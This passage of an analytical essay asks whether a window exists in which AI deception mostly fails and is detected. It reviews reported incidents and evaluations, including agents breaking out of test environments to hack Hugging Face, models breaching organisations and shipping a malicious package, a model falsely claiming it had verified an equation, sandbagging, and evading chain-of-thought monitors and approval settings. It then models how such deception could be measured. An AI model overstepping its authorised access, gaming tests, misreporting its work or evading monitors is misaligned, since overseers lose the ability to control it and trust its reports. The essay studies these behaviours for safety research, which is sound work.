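The delay is also longer than nine days if it is counted from when the behaviour behind the attack appeared. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that this behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Outside investigators could not examine most of that period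 because OpenAI asked METR, which tests AI agents, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI claims that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the delay happened because those safeguards weren't running, and it isn't evidence that the agents were good at hiding. Developers are most likely to relax their safeguards in internal tests, where they also try out their newest models.

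The summary in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes unauthorised messages between agents and unauthorised access to systems, neither of which requires a person to believe something false. But Fortune (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a cybersecurity test. If OpenAI had accepted a score obtained that way, it would have been misled about what its models could do. The agents may not have regarded this as cheating, so the incident is at best a borderline case of deception.

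Anthropic's incidents took longer to become public. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests. The tests dated back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. Detection took no longer than that interval and may have been much quicker. These incidents were again break-ins rather than deception, with the possible exception of a malicious software package from one of the models, which ran on 15 systems. Anyone who installed it because they thought it was harmless was successfully deceived.

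The UK's AI Security Institute has recorded more obvious attempts to deceive people, though only in simulation. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges modelled on real cases in which AI models had attacked open-source software projects. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive a project's developers, or first made useful contributions to win their trust. It took malicious actions outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Other language models played all the outsiders, so no real developers were deceived. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

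### Problems found before release

A developer can learn from a model with less risk to users if it hasn't released it. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Users never encountered any deception those tests may have revealed, and OpenAI can study it before the next release. However, a model can exceed its authority openly, so the decision to shelve this one doesn't show that testers caught a skilled deceiver.

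GPT-5.6 Sol provides a smaller but clearer example of deception. Forkast, citing the model's system card, reports that Sol updated a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. Anyone who can see the record of the model's actions can easily expose such a lie, but a colleague who receives only the draft would find that much harder.

### Counting incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 of the cases, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to conceal something, and in five it could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it.

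These incidents seem to be evidence for a detectable stage, since the agents attempted deception without being told to and left traces that a developer could find. But an agent that had successfully erased its logs would have been much less likely to appear in the collection. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

The collection also cannot show whether deception is becoming more common. Eighteen cases come from METR's tests. METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and, after a quick review, chose these 18 as the most interesting. Another 21 cases come from Anthropic's system cards. Thirteen of these involve Mythos Preview, seven involve Opus 4.7 and only one involves Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have watched it more closely and described more of what it found.

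The number of incidents on any public list is roughly

uses × attempts per use × share caught × share published

Suppose a new model attempts deception half as often as the last one, but people use it four times as much and its developer catches twice as large a share of the attempts. The number of recorded incidents will quadruple even though the model is more honest. Delays in detection instead make the count too low. If only half of all incidents come to light within three months, a list compiled three months after a release will miss half of those from the first days and more of the later ones, so the newest model will look safer than it is.

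### The selection problem

The most serious gap in these records is that nobody reports a deception that works completely. Failed attempts are easier to find, because the intended victim may complain or a developer may investigate. We should therefore expect the records to show mostly failures, even if most deception succeeds.

The next table shows two imaginary models that produce exactly the same record.

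| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful deceptions | 600 | 24 |
| Share of successes recorded | 2% | 50% |
| Successes on record | 12 | 12 |
| Failed deceptions | 400 | 400 |
| Share of failures recorded | 50% | 50% |
| Failures on record | 200 | 200 |

In both records, about 94% of the known attempts failed, yet Model A succeeds 60% of the time and Model B less than 6%. By the definition used here, Model A is past the window and Model B is still well within it. Collecting more incidents of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, because both records would grow in the same proportions. To do that, we would need to know what share of successful deceptions gets recorded.

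System cards have the same problem, although their monitors examine a whole sample of conversations instead of waiting for complaints. OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of the deception in conversations that somebody had already identified as deceptive. Any deception that nobody had recognised would be missing from that test set, so failing to catch it would not lower the monitor's score.

OpenAI has tried to estimate how its newer monitor for coding agents would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour. For the GPT-5.5 card, it removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still flagged it. With the full instructions, the monitor gave serious real cases a grade of at least 3 97.6% of the time, though there were only 21 such cases. Without the relevant description, it still gave at least a 2 to 95% of the cases it had graded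 3, but it gave a 3 to fewer than half. OpenAI's staff mainly review grades 3 and 4, so they would probably overlook many cases of a new kind even though the monitor had detected something wrong. The experiment also used only cases OpenAI already knew about, so it could not include deception that both its staff and its monitor had missed.

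## How the window could be measured over time

Nobody appears to have tracked deception across several generations of models with the same tests and detectors. Doing so would require measuring, in each generation, how often models attempt deception without being told to, how often detectors catch the attempts, and how often the attempts succeed.

### Measuring success

Win rates are easy to collect but can be a misleading measure of deception. In one game run by Engels and colleagues, a model hides a flaw in a working program. It wins if the program still passes its ordinary tests, gives a wrong result on an input the model has chosen, and gets past another model that inspects the code. More capable models won more often, and attackers' ratings rose faster with general ability than inspectors' ratings did. But among flaws that worked, those written by more capable models were no more likely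 to get past the inspector. A developer who tracked only the win rate would therefore mistake what was mostly an improvement in programming for an improvement in deception.

Change in belief is closer to what a deceiver aims for. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports it as an odds ratio, with a maximum of 3.6 compared with a baseline that used no AI. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the baseline changes 20% of people's minds, the odds are 0.25, and multiplying them by 3.6 gives 0.9, or 47% of people. If the baseline changes 50%, the same ratio gives 78%. Comparing model generations therefore requires both the baseline and the ratio. A change in belief also doesn't show whether the person acted on it, and it includes honest persuasion unless the testers know the claim was false.

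The payoff, in money, points or a decision, shows what the deceiver gained but not how. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, describes a test that records suspicion as well as the payoff. A person chooses between job applicants with help from an AI assistant that has been secretly instructed to get the less qualified one picked. Without an assistant, or with a neutral one, people almost always chose correctly. The table shows the results of 109 sessions with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the saboteur.

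| | Suspicious (%) | Not suspicious (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong applicant chosen | 3 | 43 |
| Right applicant chosen | 14 | 40 |

The sabotage failed 54% of the time, but people were suspicious in only 17% of sessions. This model therefore meets the window's condition that deception usually fails, but not its condition that detectors usually catch it. A developer relying on these people's suspicions would have learned little from most of the failures.

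Some of the model's success at sabotage came from its speed. Human researchers who played the saboteur did slightly worse than the model, partly because they typed slowly and people consulted them less. When Phuong and colleagues delayed the model's replies, its rate of successful, unsuspected sabotage fell by eight percentage points.

### Measuring detection

Accuracy above chance is the simplest measure of detection, but very different detectors can have the same accuracy. On an even mix of honest and deceptive cases, a detector that catches 95% of the deceptive cases and wrongly flags 75% of the honest ones is right 60% of the time, and a detector that catches 25% and wrongly flags 5% is also right 60% of the time.

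Holding the false-alarm rate fixed removes this ambiguity. If the rate stays at 1% for every model generation and the share of deception caught falls, the detector is doing worse. Testers need many cases known to be honest, because with only 100, a single answer determines the 1% threshold. The measure doesn't show whether anyone would act on the alarms, most of which may be false when deception is rare.

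The delay before discovery shows whether detection comes in time to be useful. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. But a deception that nobody discovers has no delay to record, so an average over known cases will be too short, just as incident records contain too few successes. To avoid this, a developer could have a model put 100 false claims into internal reports on known dates, then count how many its staff found within a week, a month and three months. The total would include the claims they never found. Planted claims may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, but the developer could still compare one generation of models with the next.

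### Frozen and updated detectors

If detection rates fall from one generation of models to the next, either the models have become better at deceiving or the detectors have got worse. To tell which, testers need a frozen set of detectors, meaning the same people, models and tests for every generation. Results against this set show how fast deceptive skill is growing, but not whether deception would work today, because developers can use better detectors than they had two years ago. To find out when the window closes, testers also need to test each model against the best detectors available when it comes out.

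Keeping detectors the same over time is hard because people learn from experience and leave, companies withdraw models, and test questions leak into training data. The problem is easy to solve in chess, where Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put their ratings on an outside scale by having the models play Stockfish, a chess program, at several fixed skill levels. Deception has no equivalent program, but saved copies of open-weight models could serve as the fixed reference, since no company can withdraw them. Human judges are harder to keep constant because, even if a tester recruits new people by the same method each time, the public's experience of AI will still change.

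A frozen detector also stops being informative once every new model evades it. Testers should therefore replace detectors one at a time and run the old and new ones on the same generation of models. This overlap lets them join the two parts of the series and tell whether a higher detection rate comes from models that deceive less well or from a better detector.

### The length of the window in Elo points

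Elo ratings give a rough way to turn these measurements into a number of generations. Suppose detectors have a rating of 1500 and a deceiver starts at 1100. If the deceiver gains the same number of points each generation, and the detectors also gain a fixed number, then

generations below even odds = starting gap / (deceiver's gain − detectors' gain), rounded up

The next table shows the deceiver's success rate, calculated with the Elo formula, when the deceiver gains 100 points a generation. The frozen detectors stay at 1500, and the updated ones gain 50 points a generation.

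| Generation | Deceiver's rating | Success against frozen detectors (%) | Success against updated detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1100 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1200 | 15 | 12 |
| 3 | 1300 | 24 | 15 |
| 4 | 1400 | 36 | 19 |
| 5 | 1500 | 50 | 24 |
| 6 | 1600 | 64 | 30 |
| 7 | 1700 | 76 | 36 |
| 8 | 1800 | 85 | 43 |
| 9 | 1900 | 91 | 50 |

The deceiver stays below even odds for four generations against frozen detectors and for eight against updated ones. If it gained 200 points a generation and the detectors gained none, it would succeed 9%, 24% and then 50% of the time in successive generations, so only two generations would be below even odds. If the detectors gained as much as the deceiver, it would never reach even odds.

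These figures assume that models attempt deception from the start. Suppose instead that a model waits until it has at least a one-in-three chance of success. Against frozen detectors, only generation 4 would attempt deception with a less than even chance of success, so the window would shrink from four generations to one. At 200 points a generation, the window would disappear, because the deceiver's chance of success would rise from 24% to 50% in one generation. Against the updated detectors, the window would still last two generations. These numbers illustrate Kokotajlo's argument that waiting shortens the window much more than a moderate change in the rate of progress does.

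The choice of even odds as the threshold also affects when the window closes. A model with a 9% success rate has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Someone who could tolerate only a 1% success rate would need detectors about 800 points ahead of the deceiver. By that standard, the window in the example had closed before generation 1.

The weakest assumption is that skill rises steadily. It may stay flat at first, then rise and level off, and in some games it may not rise at all. Engels and colleagues simulated a scenario in which an AI tries to escape from a company while another model monitors it. Skill at escaping hardly changed with general ability, so under the formula the window would never close. In the main example, an error of 100 points in the starting gap would also move the closing date by a generation. Ratings measure only success, so testers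 would still have to check that detectors were catching most attempts.

### From generations to weeks

How long four generations last depends on whether we count models from all developers or from just one. If a new model took the top place on the general capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every seven weeks, four changes of leader would take 28 weeks. Developers usually take longer to replace their own models. Google published safety results for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. That is two successors in 11 months, so four would take about 22 months at that rate.

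The same 100-point gain shouldn't be assumed for both timescales. A new leader may be only slightly ahead of the model it replaces, which often comes from another company, while a developer's next major model may be far ahead of its previous one. Plotting deception ratings against release dates and estimating the gain per month would be safer.

The window's practical value depends on its length relative to the time a developer needs to respond. If she needs six months to collect failed attempts, find their cause and test a fix on a new model, she has one chance to learn in a 28-week window and three in a 22-month window.

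### How many trials it takes

A series is useful only if its errors are smaller than the changes it is meant to reveal. Suppose testers want to know whether a model's success rate is 55% or only 50%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of finding one that is (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of independent trials they need is

n = ((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)²

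which comes to about 780. In Elo terms, the difference between 50% and 55% is only 35 points, about a third of a generation in the example.

That calculation compares one model with a fixed 50%. Comparing two generations takes more trials because both results are uncertain. Telling 50% from 55% would require about 1,565 trials of each model. Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect, and the step from 36% to 50% needs about 195 of each model. Developers would most like to see the first step in the table, from 9% to 15%. It needs about 460 trials of each model, more than twice as many as the step from 36% to 50%, although both steps represent 100 points.

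Human trials also take people's time, 130 hours for 780 trials at ten minutes each. Asking 78 people to do ten trials each would give less information than asking 780 people to do one each. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, those 780 trials would give only as much information as about 410 independent ones.

Testers can save some effort by giving every model the same cases. In their poker contest, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play each shuffled series of hands twice, with the players' cards and seats swapped the second time, which removed much of the luck. A deception test could likewise reuse the same job applicants or quiz questions, as long as they stayed out of the models' training data.

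Most existing tests are much smaller. Phuong and colleagues gave each model 50 attempts at each challenge. No model succeeded at one challenge, in which an assistant secretly tries to make its user miss a meeting and then hide the evidence. Zero successes in 50 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 7%, which could be serious for an assistant that manages thousands of inboxes.

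### When a model doesn't try its hardest

To measure how well a model can deceive, testers have to get it to deceive as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. If the model refuses or holds back, or the prompt is poor, the test gives only a lower bound on the model's skill, and the window may close sooner than testers expect.

Refusals are the easiest problem to handle. Engels and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of their escape scenario because it refused to play, which was better than recording its refusals as losses. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. Counting refusals as failures gives a success rate of 12%, which makes the model look bad at deception even though it succeeds in most of its attempts. Testers should report the refusal rate and the success rate per attempt separately.

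A model that holds back during testing is a worse problem because testers may not notice, as happened in the sandbagging audit. Extra training restored the hidden abilities in that audit, so testers could train a copy of each model to deceive before measuring how well it does so.

Even a cooperative model needs a good prompt. Phuong and colleagues developed their prompts on Gemini and reused the best ones for other companies' models, so they were less confident in those models' results. Prompts also improve over time, which can exaggerate a newer model's skill relative to an older one's. To avoid this, testers should retest older models whenever they find a better prompt.

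Developers acknowledge that their tests may understate what a model can do. Anthropic (2025) claims in a pilot risk report that its models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but adds that it is not highly confident in how well it elicited them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company does in its tests.

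A fair estimate of the window requires a test that gets the best performance from detectors as well as deceivers. A test with untrained detectors, like the crewmates in the Minecraft game before their training, can underestimate how well deception can be detected and make the window look shorter than it could be.

### What developers already track

Google DeepMind has the most explicit published scheme among those covered here. Version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, included an exploratory section on deceptive alignment. The current version, 3.1, published in April 2026, includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both abilities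 that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

Google DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from using the model internally. If that risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought. The framework has a separate, exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which concerns people misusing a model to change others' beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

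Neither level includes a number. In its commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the tracked levels but complains that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed thresholds for a suite of five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. They would consider a model incapable of severe harm through scheming unless it passed at least four of the stealth tests and at least nine of the situational awareness tests. To pass a stealth test, a model has to perform at the level of the top half of the people who tried it. The researchers wanted to use the top 5% instead, but as few as five people had attempted some of the tests. To pass a situational awareness test, a model has to succeed more than 20% of the time.

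Google DeepMind has used this suite on later models and reported the results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 3.1 Pro card and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026).

| Models | Stealth tests passed | Situational awareness tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models in the original study | 2 of 5 | 3 of 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 11 |
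| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Stronger, but inconsistent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | No separate result | No separate result |

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one of these, a human has to approve the agent's work every few actions, and the agent can reach its goal only by changing that setting. The model still didn't reach the company's alert threshold. If these results are typical, models are learning to understand their circumstances faster than they are learning to evade oversight. That would threaten the window, because a model that understands its circumstances but is still poor at stealth has good reason to delay deception until it improves.

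The table is a poor time series, however, because the number of stealth tests changed, one result is only a comparison, and the company didn't test Gemini 3.5 Flash separately, having judged it no more capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the relevant respects. That may be a sensible way to decide whether a release is safe, but it leaves a gap in the trend data. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card also doesn't mention the new tracked level for stealth, although the card came out a month after the framework that introduced that level.

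Gemini 4 Argon has since replaced these models at the top of Google's range. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation, and its assessment of weapons risks covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model is much more aware of being tested than its predecessors, and that Google can't rule out that it has reached various thresholds. When it has a reason to, the model can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought, but this makes it worse at hard tasks. That drop in performance is worth tracking separately, because if later models could hide their reasoning without it, an important sign of deception would have disappeared.

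Other developers measure different things. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers behaviour related to loss of control and, separately, the capability for harmful manipulation. Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), noted that Google DeepMind's tests of deceptive alignment measured capability but not propensity. Those tests therefore can't show when the window opens.

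Google's alert thresholds are a good idea for any developer who tracks deception. An alert is meant to go off early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next full test, so the threshold has to be lower when the skill grows faster or tests are less frequent. Suppose the critical level is a 50% success rate in the Elo example with frozen detectors. A developer who tests every generation could set the alert at 36%, but one who tests every second generation would have to set it at 24%.

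### What would count for and against a window

The clearest evidence for a window would be that several successive generations of models attempted deception unprompted, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and updated detectors caught most of them at a fixed false-alarm rate. Over the same period, the success rate in tests that instruct models to deceive should rise gradually. The evidence would be stronger if models that had never seen the planted or reused tests kept making attempts that testers could predict would fail, since this would mean the models weren't waiting until they were likely to succeed.

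The clearest evidence against a window would be many model generations that never attempt deception unprompted, followed by one that does and that already succeeded more than half the time in instructed tests. A sudden jump in skill between two releases would also count against a window if the last model before the jump had never tried to deceive anyone. A generation whose attempts mostly failed would count against it too if the failures went unnoticed, as most of the failed sabotage did in the hiring test, because developers can't learn from failures they don't see.

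Some patterns would be misleading. If detection holds up just because the tests are old and familiar, the developer has learned only about the tests. Falling success in instructed tests may be the pattern that worried Jermyn, so testers should try extra training before they accept the decline as real. And if models never attempt deception unprompted, instructed tests can measure how much damage they could do if they were waiting to deceive, but not whether they are waiting.
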